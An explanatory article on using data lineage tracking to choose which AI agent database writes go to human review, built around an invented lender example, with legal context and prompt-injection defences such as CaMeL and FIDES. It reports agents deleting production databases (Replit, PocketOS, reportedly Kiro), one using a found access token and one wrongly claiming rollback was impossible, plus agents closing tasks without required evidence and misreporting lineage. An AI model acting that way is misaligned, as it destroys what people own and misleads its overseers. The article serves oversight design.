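# Using data provenance tracking to decide which AI agent actions need human oversight

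## What provenance tracking is and how it could direct human attention

Data provenance is a record of which inputs, operations and actors produced a piece of data. Database researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly so that people could explain and check results. For example, an analyst who sees an odd figure in a report may want to know which source rows it came from. Lineage is the part of provenance that shows which data came from which. People usually draw it as a graph, in which each lineage edge records that a process used one item of data to produce another.

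An analyst normally follows those edges backward, from a result to its sources, but can also follow them forward, from a change to everything that depends on it. AI agents (programs built on large language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) now write to databases, tickets, documents and other shared records faster than people can check. If an organisation could see what each change affects, its staff could review the changes that affect a credit limit, a payment or a medical order, and let the rest through without review.

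### Agents that change records

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that most agents that work with data still only read it, and uses a tax example to illustrate the shift to writing. An agent that pulls financial statements to estimate last quarter's revenue may produce a wrong figure, but one that reconciles the accounts, overwrites earlier filings and submits the return may make the same mistake and leave the company with a false legal document. Each of the second agent's steps is an agent write, meaning any change an AI agent makes to stored data, whether an insert, update, deletion, document edit or saved memory.

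One request can set off more than the agent asked for. Ang and colleagues describe a single web request that triggers business logic on a server, which launches background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. They argue that the benefits of such automation build up slowly over many successes, while failures cause sudden damage that is hard to reverse. An error in a system of record can also spread before anyone detects it.

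Ordinary database controls do little to limit this spread. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory where Ang and colleagues work, pointed out in a May 2026 post that access control governs who can access data and integrity constraints govern what a database will store, but neither governs where the data goes afterwards.

Three failures in live (production) systems made write access a public concern. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the deletion happened during a freeze on all changes and erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's output wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion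 and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases.

In April 2026, Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, said that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in one call to its hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, doesn't name the customer but confirms the call. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. But according to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made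 through the same route.

Accounts of the Amazon case conflict more sharply. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that an Amazon Web Services system went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that a user had misconfigured a role, and that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. DAPLab's post attributes a 13-hour outage to Kiro without mentioning Amazon's denial, so the case is weaker evidence than the post suggests. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for production access.

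All of these incidents were deletions. A platform that required a person to approve every deletion in production would have prevented the Replit and PocketOS losses without tracking lineage. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents with write access need limits, but not that those limits need to depend on the data's lineage.

The argument for lineage rests on writes that look ordinary but can have wide effects. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes makers of heating and cooling equipment that use agents to classify the data their machines send in. The agent writes its classifications to a catalog, and an error there can pass into every report and application that uses the catalog. Such a write may fill one field with a valid value, and nothing in its form shows how much depends on it. Even the PocketOS deletion was partly like this. Abdelwahab remarks that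 Railway's interface treats "production" and "staging" (a copy for testing) alike, though any engineer knows the difference.

### Tracing, granularity, reach and influence

Ikeda, Park and Widom (2011) give the standard definitions of backward and forward tracing in *Provenance for Generalized Map and Reduce Workflows*. Backward tracing finds the inputs that contributed to a given output. Forward tracing finds the outputs derived from a given input, and they suggest using it to track how errors spread. In their example, a workflow rates films from social media posts. Someone surprised to see *Twilight* on the list of good films traces back one step and finds a median rating of 9 from more than 1,000 ratings, then traces back again to the posts and finds many enthusiastic ones from teenage fans. Forward tracing would start from a single post and find which entries on the final lists it contributed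 to.

A trace of that kind covers only derivations that have already happened, but a reviewer wants to know about a bad write before the next job reads it. The tracker therefore has to predict where the data will go, either from the code of the downstream jobs or from what those jobs read on earlier runs.

How useful lineage is depends on its granularity, meaning whether it is recorded for whole tables, columns, rows or single values. Table-level lineage can show that a report uses the customer table, but not whether the report uses the one field that an agent has just changed.

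The distinction between reach and influence matters most for the number of alarms. A write reaches a record if a lineage path connects them, and influences it if the record would have been different without the write. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) has an example that shows the difference. A travel portal keeps one table of agencies and another of tours, and a query lists every agency that offers a boat tour, with its phone number. BayTours offers two boat tours, one in Santa Cruz and one in Monterey. The lineage of its line in the result contains the agency's own row and the rows for both tours. Yet either tour alone would put BayTours on the list, so removing one would not change the result.

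Suppose an agent deletes the Santa Cruz tour. The deletion reaches the BayTours line, because the tour was part of its lineage, but the line doesn't change. If the agent then deletes the Monterey tour as well, the BayTours line disappears. A tracker that flags writes based on reach will therefore raise some false alarms, while one that tests each write separately for influence may miss the first of two deletions that together cause damage. Reach is also easier to establish, because it requires only a path through a graph, while influence requires a comparison with a version of the data in which the write never happened.

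### Where the methods come from

According to Cheney and colleagues, people used to trust data under central control, so databases needed little provenance tracking. Data became harder to trust once organisations began to copy and combine it from many places.

An early setting for provenance tracking was the data warehouse, a central database that gathers copies of data from many sources for analysis. *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* (Cui and Widom, 2000) defined the lineage of an item as the exact set of source data that produced it. For a single database operation, the lineage is the largest set of rows that together reproduce the item and nothing else, with every row contributing something.

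Their example is a list of "promising" industries, drawn from tables of share prices, company earnings and past purchases. An industry is listed if one of its stocks closed above the average price the investor paid and has a price-earnings ratio below 40. Tracing the entry for the computer industry returns four rows, all about a stock called BBB: one price, one earnings figure and two purchases. A second computer company, CCC, appears in all three source tables but is not in the lineage, because it did not help put the industry on the list. A table-level trace would have returned the same three tables whichever stock was responsible.

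A year later, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance covers the source data that explains why a result exists, while where-provenance covers the places its values came from. In the travel query, the BayTours phone number comes from the agency's row, and the tour rows help explain why the line exists but don't supply the number. Catching consequential errors requires tracking more than copied values. A credit limit computed from a customer's income depends on the customer's file, even though it may not copy any value from it.

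Knowing which rows contributed to a result doesn't always show how the result depends on them. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example of a query with two results that have the same two contributing rows, although the query can compute one result from the first row alone and the other from the second alone. If someone stops trusting one of the rows, only one result can still be computed from the other row alone, and the list of contributors doesn't show which. The paper's solution is to attach a provenance polynomial to each result, an algebraic expression that records how the inputs were combined.

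Different systems also needed a common vocabulary to exchange provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three basic concepts: entities (things such as a document or a database row), activities (processes that use and generate entities) and agents (whoever or whatever bears responsibility). An AI agent and the clerk who corrects its work are both agents in PROV.

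These methods only partly fit AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records of agent runs, describes PROV as a conceptual model with no interface for querying what an agent did. It also finds that two widely used lineage tools, OpenLineage and Apache Atlas, work at a coarser level than an agent's individual calls to models and tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that most provenance work in that area amounts to static logging for accountability, and that few projects keep lineage as a live structure that someone can query. Static logs help investigators after damage has occurred, but deciding which writes to hold back requires a lineage graph that is up to date when the decision is made.

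### A lender's agent

In an invented example, a lender's AI customer-service agent makes 10,000 writes a day to one customer table. The table feeds both a dashboard where the service team monitors its workload and a nightly job that recalculates every customer's credit limit.

One customer calls to correct her phone number. Another calls to report a monthly income of $3,200, and the agent stores $32,000. The two writes are nearly identical in form, because each time the same agent uses the same permissions to update one field in one row of the same table with a valid value. An error in the phone number would lead to a wasted call, but the nightly job uses the wrong income to set a credit limit the customer cannot afford.

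Having people check every write would defeat the purpose of having the agent. At two minutes each, 10,000 writes would take about 333 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 42 people. A single reviewer could check a random one in fifty, but would miss the wrong income 98 times out of 100.

The proposal is to trace each agent write forward through the lineage graph and escalate it, meaning send it to a person for a decision, if the trace reaches a consequential record. A record is consequential if a decision or effect depends on it and would be costly or hard to reverse if the record were wrong. In the lender's case, the credit limit is consequential and the dashboard, at first sight, is not. The phone number write passes because it leads only to the dashboard, while the income write is escalated because it leads to the credit limit. The job runs at night, so the reviewer has until the evening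 to compare the income figure with the customer's payslip.

For this to work, the lender has to know which records matter, which is not always obvious. If a manager starts using the dashboard to decide which customers to chase for late payments, the dashboard becomes consequential and the tracker's list of important records is out of date.

The trace also has to be nearly complete. Edge recall measures this as the share of real data dependencies that the lineage graph contains. Suppose an analyst exports the customer table to a spreadsheet every Friday, and the debt-collection team works from that spreadsheet. If no edge records the export, a write that leads to a collection notice looks the same as one that has no further effect. A missing edge is harder to discover than a false alarm because nobody is called to review the write, so nobody learns that the trace was wrong.

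Finally, the flagged share has to be small enough for people to review with some care. The lender fails this test with table-level lineage because the nightly job reads the customer table, so all 10,000 writes are traced to a credit limit and sent to a person. This is over-flagging, marking writes as consequential because the tracking is too coarse to rule them out. It is a risk in any dual-purpose system, where the same store serves both routine and consequential uses. Column-level lineage would rule out the writes to phone numbers. If that left 200 writes a day to fields the job does use, one reviewer could check them in a little under seven hours.

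## List the records where an error has serious consequences

A forward trace is useful only if people have already marked the records where a mistake would do serious harm, so that the lender can check whether a write reaches one of them. Almost every write reaches something downstream, even if only a backup or an activity log, so the lender learns very little from finding that one does. Counting the downstream items doesn't help either, because a phone number might appear on forty internal screens while a customer's income, where an error could do more harm, feeds a single nightly job.

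### Start from decisions and work back

It is easier to draw up the list by starting with the decisions an organisation makes and the effects it has on the outside world than by going through the database field by field. Examples include paying a supplier, setting a credit limit, rejecting a job applicant, ordering a drug, filing a tax return, granting access to a system and changing a production setting. There are far fewer of these than there are fields, and somebody is usually already responsible for each. Checking every field is slow, and it works badly for a field like income, which matters only because of what other jobs do with it.

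The person responsible names the record that holds the decision, and engineers trace backward from it to the fields used to compute it. At the lender, they trace the credit limit back through the nightly job to the customer's income, repayment history and current debts. Those fields don't need their own entries in the list, because a forward trace from any of them reaches the credit limit. If the backward trace finds no inputs to the credit limit, the lineage graph is missing edges.

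Outside effects are harder to trace, because the data trail can stop before the harm starts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage" that runs from source data through inference and decision to the action, its effect and the feedback. Few organisations will have records of all these stages. Where no record of the effect exists, the last record before it has to serve as the end point, such as the row that triggers a letter in the mailing system.

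Decisions that people make belong on the list too. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) count a process as automated decision-making even if it only produces information that a person then uses to decide. Their framework draws on English administrative law, in which courts review the whole process of a decision, from the steps before it to its effects. Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide that process into technical and organisational parts and ask what records each part needs for later review. By that standard, a loan officer who reads a customer's income off a screen before approving a loan is part of the lender's system, and the approval is an end point.

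### Score each record

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lists eleven factors that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the act's high-risk list. They include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can avoid the outcome, how vulnerable they are, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. The article applies to whole AI systems, but the same factors work for single records.

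It has no factor for how long an error goes unnoticed. This matters a lot for agent writes because an agent can repeat a mistake in thousands of rows before anyone complains.

The table shows scores from 0 to 3 for three of the lender's records on four criteria. The scores are judgements, and another lender might reasonably set some of them a point higher or lower.

| Criterion | 0 means | 3 means | Credit limit | Debt-collection notice | Workload dashboard |
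|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Only staff who use the record | Many people, or someone in a weak position | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| How much | A few minutes' nuisance | Loss of health, home or livelihood | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Can anyone undo it | Correcting the record repairs everything | Nothing repairs it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Time before anyone notices | Same day | Over a month, or never | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 9 | 8 | 1 |

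The credit limit scores highest because its errors stay hidden. A clerk can lower a limit in seconds, but the customer may already have borrowed money she can't repay, and the lender may only find out when she misses a payment months later. The recipient of a wrong collection notice calls to complain within days. The notice still scores 8 because it goes to people who may already be short of money, and an apology doesn't fully undo the harm. If the dashboard is wrong, the service team has too few people on one shift.

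Adding up the scores can understate how serious an error is. A transfer to the wrong foreign account might score 0 for time to notice, because the bank spots it at once, and still be impossible to recover. The lender should therefore list any record that scores 3 for the size of the harm or for irreversibility, whatever its total. Under a similar exception in Article 7, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The total at which a write should go to a person is a separate decision that depends partly on how many reviewers the lender has.

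### What the law already treats as consequential

Laws on automated decisions provide a minimum list. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. According to a summary by the software consultancy INNOQ, these include school admissions, hiring and dismissal, eligibility for public benefits, and credit scoring. A recital to the Act explains that credit scores determine people's access to money and essential services such as housing and electricity.

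The duties attached to that list don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Technical standards and national authorities wouldn't have been ready by the original date. A system already in service when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that launches a credit-scoring model in mid-2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties.

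Once the rules apply, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the database searched. The appliedAI Institute notes that the act doesn't specify what data other high-risk systems must record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls won't satisfy the article where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. Regulators don't have to accept that reading. Read literally, the article could allow the lender's log to show an income of $32,000 going into the model and a credit limit coming out, without showing that a customer-service agent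 had typed the figure that afternoon.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. This seems to allow a person to review only some actions, but the article gives no method for choosing them. The law also applies to larger units than a lineage tracker does. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines, still in draft in mid-2026, classify a whole system as high-risk if its broad purpose includes one high-risk use.

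The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, the "solely" makes this narrower than their own definition. Article 22 may well apply to the lender's nightly job, since nobody looks at a limit before it takes effect. But it concerns the decision itself and doesn't require a lender to record which process wrote each input.

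In the United States, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

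The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about access to education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to technology that "materially influences" such a decision, which means that the output is both more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A lineage path can't establish this on its own, because it shows only that data reached a decision. Routine work such as customer-service triage falls outside the law unless it materially influences eligibility, pricing or access. That line can be hard to draw. When the lender's agent updates customer details, the work looks clerical, but one extra zero in an income changes a credit decision.

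Companies must keep records of their compliance for three years. If a decision goes against a consumer, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how to request further details, including the sources of the personal data it used. The consumer can also have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. Naming the sources of data is the closest the law comes to requiring lineage, but a general description of each source could be enough.

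These rights also depend on an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or a reduced service. The customer whose income the agent recorded as $32,000 gets more credit than she should, so she would probably receive no notice. A lender that copied its list of harmful errors from the statute would miss this error.

In its 2013 principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, the Basel Committee asks the largest international banks to assemble accurate and complete figures on their risks, and banks often use lineage to show where those figures came from. The principles are meant to give a bank an accurate view of its own risks, so a lineage system built for them may stop at the risk report and not cover an individual customer's credit limit. The AI Act's logging article, GDPR Article 22 and the Colorado law do not specifically require lineage, so an organisation that wants to trace agent writes will mostly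 have to do so for its own reasons.

### Label data at scale

A lender could list its important decisions in an afternoon, but a company with thousands of databases needs some automation. Meta has described how it labels data for privacy across more than 100 data systems and over 100 million schemas (descriptions of how data is structured). It keeps a central inventory of its data assets and uses one set of labels, so that the same kind of data gets the same label everywhere. On Facebook Dating, for example, the field for a user's religious views is labeled "faith spirituality", and Meta's privacy rules limit what its engineers can do with it.

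Software proposes most of the labels. It samples values from each field, then uses fixed rules for easy cases, such as dates and phone numbers, and machine-learning models for the rest. If its confidence is above a threshold, it can assign the label automatically; otherwise a developer checks the proposal. Scanning alone produced false positives, because a 64-bit integer might be a timestamp or a user's identifier. Meta also found that labels assigned outside the developers' normal work often arrived late and caused confusion, so it now asks developers to label data in the code when they create it. If lineage shows that a field is an exact copy of another, it gets an equivalent label.

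The inventory and the shared vocabulary would carry over well to consequential records. The classifiers would help less, because Meta's labels describe what the data is, and the consequences of an error depend on how the data is used. Software can recognise incomes from a sample of values, but it can't tell from the sample that a nightly job uses them to set credit limits. The way labels are copied would also need to change. Meta's method passes a label between identical copies, but a credit limit is calculated, so its label has to pass backward to the fields used in the calculation. A practical approach is for people to label the end points, such as credit limits, and use lineage to find the fields behind them.

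### How the list goes wrong

Leaving a record off the list entirely is the more dangerous failure. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people who build and run a system don't think to record parts of the process that later turn out to matter. The debt-collection team's Friday spreadsheet is a likely example at the lender, because the engineers may not know it exists and the collectors may not think of it as part of a data system.

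To find these records, the lender can start with everything that leaves the company, such as letters, payments and reports to credit agencies, and ask what each one relies on. Asking engineers for important tables won't reveal them. Past complaints also help, since each shows where an error reached somebody. The lender also needs a rule for records that nobody has scored. If the tracker treats them as harmless, any record missing from the list will also escape oversight. A verdict of "unknown" is safer, although the tracker will return many of these in the first months.

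Labels can also become wrong as data changes, and new data may have none, according to Meta. Suppose the lender starts texting login codes to customers' phones. A wrong digit in a phone number could now lock a customer out of her account, but a classifier would give the column the same label as before because its name and the kind of values it holds haven't changed. If the list of end points already includes account access, a trace from the phone number will find the new path, provided the graph includes it.

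The provenance graph doesn't change when a person finds a new use for an existing end point. If the manager starts using the workload dashboard to choose which customers to chase, no new job reads the data, so no new edge appears. The only protection is to write down why the dashboard counted as harmless and to check now and then whether the reason still holds. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that any such status should come with a record of the rule behind it, its limits and the conditions it depends on. A form with compulsory boxes won't guarantee this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, and an automatic format check rejected only those with a required field missing, so someone has to read the reasons. For the dashboard, a useful entry would be "harmless while only the service team uses it, for planning shifts", with a date on which to ask the team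 again.

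## Record what the agent read and what it wrote

The lender has marked the credit limit as a consequential record and now needs lineage edges that connect each agent write to it. Database tools can supply the edges from the customer table to the nightly job because the job's code names the columns it reads. The agent has no such code. It uses a language model to produce a number from a call transcript and some help pages, so the lender can get those edges reliably only by recording them while the agent works.

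The log needs to include reads as well as writes. Suppose the agent saves a note during one call, then reads it during another call two weeks later and changes the customer's income because of it. The note has now affected the credit limit, but a log of only writes would show two changes with no link between them.

### What one entry contains

The table shows an entry for the write that put the wrong income in the lender's records. It uses the terms of W3C PROV, the provenance standard built on entities, activities and agents.

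| PROV term | What the lender records |
|---|---|
| Activity | Tool call `update_customer`, 1 December 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Arguments, as an entity the activity used | Customer 48213, field `monthly_income`, value 32000 |
| Agent associated with the activity | Customer-service agent, release 7.2, running model version 4.1 |
| Second associated agent, in the role of caller | Customer 48213 |
| Plan the agent was following | Customer-data policy, version 9 |
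| Other entities the activity used | Transcript of call 90417; customer row, version 16; help page on income changes, version 5 |
| Entity the activity generated | Customer row, version 17 |
| Sources of the new version | Customer row, version 16; transcript of call 90417 |

The log must record the arguments that the software actually sent to the database. The agent may have told the customer that it had set her income to $3,200 when it had written a different figure. A log built from the conversation would then show the right figure while the database held the wrong one. The log also needs version numbers because the row may change again before a reviewer opens it. Version 16 also holds the old income, which the lender would need to undo the write.

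If each write records the model version, the lender can find every write by a model that later turns out to be faulty. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* recommends that every decision be attributable to an agent, a model version and, where a person took part, a named reviewer. Otherwise an engineer investigating a wrong classification months later can't tell whether it came from a model, a reviewer or a bulk import.

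The policy version shows whether the agent broke a rule or followed an old one. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of language-model agents whose permissions changed partway through a task. When the agents worked from a saved copy of the old policy, 120 of 240 runs ended in an action that the current policy prohibited, compared with one run when they reread the policy first.

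Failed attempts belong in the log too. In the prototype that Salas (2026) describes in *Correct Is Not Governed*, a retry adds a new record and leaves the failed one in place. If the database accepted an income change from the lender's agent only on the third try, a reviewer would want to see the first two.

### Formats for agents and for data jobs

PROV has no built-in terms for a prompt or a call to a language model, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Its format treats each use of a tool as an activity and links it to the model calls that informed it. Each model call is linked to its prompt, its response and the model's name and settings. Once a developer adds one line above a tool's code and puts a wrapper around the model, the software captures inputs and outputs as the agent runs.

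The format's first use was a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, a physics model scores the possible settings and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. That choice feeds into the decision about the next layer, so one error can carry through a print of thousands of layers. A researcher can query the graph backward from a strange decision to find the prompt and sensor data behind it, or forward, as the lender needs to, to find every later decision it affected.

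The evidence for PROV-AGENT is still thin. Souza and colleagues demonstrate five kinds of query on a workflow that imitates the printing project, whose live sensor link was unfinished. They give no figures for speed or storage. Their software records only an ID and a name for the agent, so the lender would have to add the release number, the caller and the policy.

OpenLineage, the open standard for data pipelines, suits the nightly job better. Its basic event describes one run of a job and lists the datasets the run read and wrote. An optional extension adds links between columns. It has no natural place for a prompt or a transcript, so a lender would probably use both formats, one for the agent and one for the jobs downstream. The two graphs join only if both use the same identifiers for the customer table and its columns. If the table is `crm.customers` in one graph and `customer_master`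 in the other, every trace from the agent stops at that table.

### Why the agent shouldn't keep its own log

An agent could write its own log, since it can describe what it has just done. The log could instead come from the runtime, the software that sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts provenance links by whether the runtime recorded them, a person or a model inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them. It rates declared links as the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a saved memory it never mentions. An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence for the same reason, since it is also model output and not a direct observation of how the model produced the answer.

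Zhang and colleagues compared lineage written by the models with lineage kept by the runtime, in teams where agents handed work to one another. Each agent had to report which item it had received, whether it had seen the original source, and how many steps the material had been through. A team's lineage counted as complete only if every agent got all of this right. In the development runs, the models' lineage was complete in about 69% of cases, and the runtime's was complete in all of them. The runtime's lineage was also complete in all 480 cases of a later test on new scenarios.

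The runtime's perfect score is unsurprising, because it was recording facts about messages it had delivered itself. The models' score depends heavily on their instructions. In a separate test, models produced complete lineage in 202 of 840 cases when told only each field's data type, and in 834 when the instructions explained what each field meant. So models can keep good records of this kind, but the lender could find out whether its own agent scored 69% or 99% only by comparing the agent's log with a runtime log, and once it had the runtime log, it wouldn't need the agent's.

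Clear instructions did much less to help agents report authority accurately. In 676 of the same 840 cases, at least one agent misreported what permission an outside party had claimed or how much weight that claim carried. These errors matter to a reviewer who needs to know whether a customer, a manager or an unverified email asked for a change.

Agents' reports that they have finished a task need the same caution. Salas gave an agent six tasks involved in taking on a new supplier, and left one without the evidence required to count it as complete. The agent reviewed its own plan, but its workflow still closed the case in all three runs. A version that checked the evidence kept the task open. Salas wrote the scenarios himself and there were only three runs, so the test shows only that this failure can happen.

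When agents work as a team, the record also has to cover the whole team. Zhang and colleagues split protected records among several agents so that no single message contained a complete one. Checking each message separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions, while checking the messages together let through none. The combined check still needs good lineage. When 15 agents each held a piece, it failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was present, and the test system allowed those actions. A lender should return a verdict of "unknown" in such cases.

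Even a runtime log covers only the tools that pass through the runtime, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found on the user's machine. The lender should also log writes at the database. That log won't show what the agent had read, but a write that appears only there is a good reason to call someone.

### Make changes to the log visible

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. An administrator with enough access can usually change them anyway, and the company that keeps the log may want to hide something. A tamper-evident log makes any such change detectable.

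Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a design based on Merkle trees, which browsers already rely on to check website certificates. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The log computes a fingerprint for each entry *e*, then combines fingerprints in pairs until one is left, called the root:

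leaf = *H*(0 ‖ *e*)  node = *H*(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The symbol ‖ means joining data end to end. The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a combined fingerprint as an entry. The log periodically signs a statement containing the current root, the number of entries and the time.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the lender supplies the entry and the neighbouring fingerprints on the path up to the root. The number of fingerprints grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so the proof needs at most 14 for one day's 10,000 writes and at most 22 for a year's 3.65 million. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. If the lender sends each evening's signed root to an outside auditor, a manager who later changes the logged $32,000 to $3,200 cannot produce a log that matches the auditor's root.

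In this design the agent writes and signs its own log entries. The signature proves that the agent made the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. It would be safer for the runtime to write and sign the entries. A Merkle tree also can't reveal a write that nobody logged, which is another reason to compare the agent's log with the database's own log.

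Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evident records in the observability and provenance systems they reviewed, including PROV-AGENT. Without such records, an outsider has to trust that whoever holds the log hasn't altered it. NovaFabric proposes tamper-evident records for agent runs, so this may change.

Permanent logs can also conflict with privacy law, because a customer may have a right to have her data erased. Malkapuram and colleagues store a fingerprint of the context instead of the context. This gives little protection to a short value such as an income, since anyone could compute the fingerprint of every plausible income and look for a match. The lender can add a long random number to each value before computing the fingerprint, and keep the value and the random number in a separate store. Deleting both removes the customer's data and leaves the tree intact.

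### Everything in the context may be a source

The hardest edge to record in a provenance graph is the one between a language model's input and its output. The runtime can log exactly which text went into the model and which text came out, but this doesn't show which parts of the input shaped the output. With a database query, that can be worked out from the query's own logic, but it can't be worked out from a language model's code.

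The safe rule is to assume that every input mattered. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to security labels, so that a model's response takes on the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions it received. The same rule works for ancestry. If *A*(*x*) is the set of original sources behind an item *x*, and the model produces *y* from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

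*A*(*y*) = *A*(*x*₁) ∪ *A*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*x*ₙ)

An original document's ancestry is just the document itself.

Suppose the agent's context holds 40 documents when the customer calls about her income: the call transcript, her customer row, 14 notes from earlier calls and 24 help pages. The agent writes one number. Under the safe rule, all 40 documents count as sources of that number, although the agent needed only the transcript. At 10,000 writes a day, contexts of this size would add 400,000 edges to the graph daily.

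Most of those edges are harmless clutter, but the 14 notes cause a problem. The agent wrote them on earlier calls, so they are agent writes that the tracker has to assess. One might record that the customer prefers evening calls. Because that note was in the context when the agent changed her income, it now has a lineage path to her credit limit. If the tracker predicts that future calls will load such notes in the same way, it will send every new note to a person, whatever the note contains.

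Ancestry also grows from one call to the next, which security researchers call label creep. If the agent saves a summary of this call, the summary has 40 sources. If a later call loads that summary along with 39 new documents, anything the agent writes then has 79 sources.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how such labels spread through a group of agents, without running any language models. Each simulated agent kept every label it had ever received. Splitting the work among more agents reduced the spread, because each agent saw less. But in the layouts that gained most, the number of connections to monitor could grow as fast as the square of the number of agents. Labels spread more through a central coordinator, a common design, than through direct connections, because the coordinator collected labels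 from every agent. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None of these layouts stopped the spread, even under ideal conditions.

This suggests an easy first step for the lender, which is to use one agent for changes to contact details and another for changes to income, each with its own notes. The preference for evening calls would then stay out of the contexts that lead to a credit limit.

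### Keep untrusted data out of the planner

A more thorough approach changes how the agent works so that fewer documents enter its context. Security researchers developed it to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes a short program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. The program might fetch the transcript, extract the income and update the customer row. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains that CaMeL runs this program in a custom interpreter that tracks each value. The interpreter can record that the new income came from the transcript and did not depend on the help pages. Zhang and colleagues add that CaMeL's rules for tool calls take account of everything a value depends on, including indirect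 sources.

To allow this precision, the programs must be written in a restricted part of Python and cannot use recursion or define their own functions. The interpreter can also no longer track a value once it enters the model's conversation, for example because the program printed or summarised it, and from then on only the safe rule applies. The approach therefore suits routine requests, such as a change of income, better than open-ended complaints, where the agent has to read the customer's letter before it can decide what to do.

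FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model call tools as usual but hides some of the results from it. If a tool returns data less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool or call a second, isolated model to extract something from the hidden text. The extracted answer goes into a new variable with its own label. At the lender, FIDES would hide the transcript, the isolated model would extract the income, and the agent would pass the result to the database without seeing it.

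FIDES can also limit the form of an answer. If the isolated model can reply only yes or no, a hidden document can pass on just one bit of information, which the system's owner may decide is too little to worry about.

Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. "With checks" means the system blocked risky actions if untrusted data might have influenced them.

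| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
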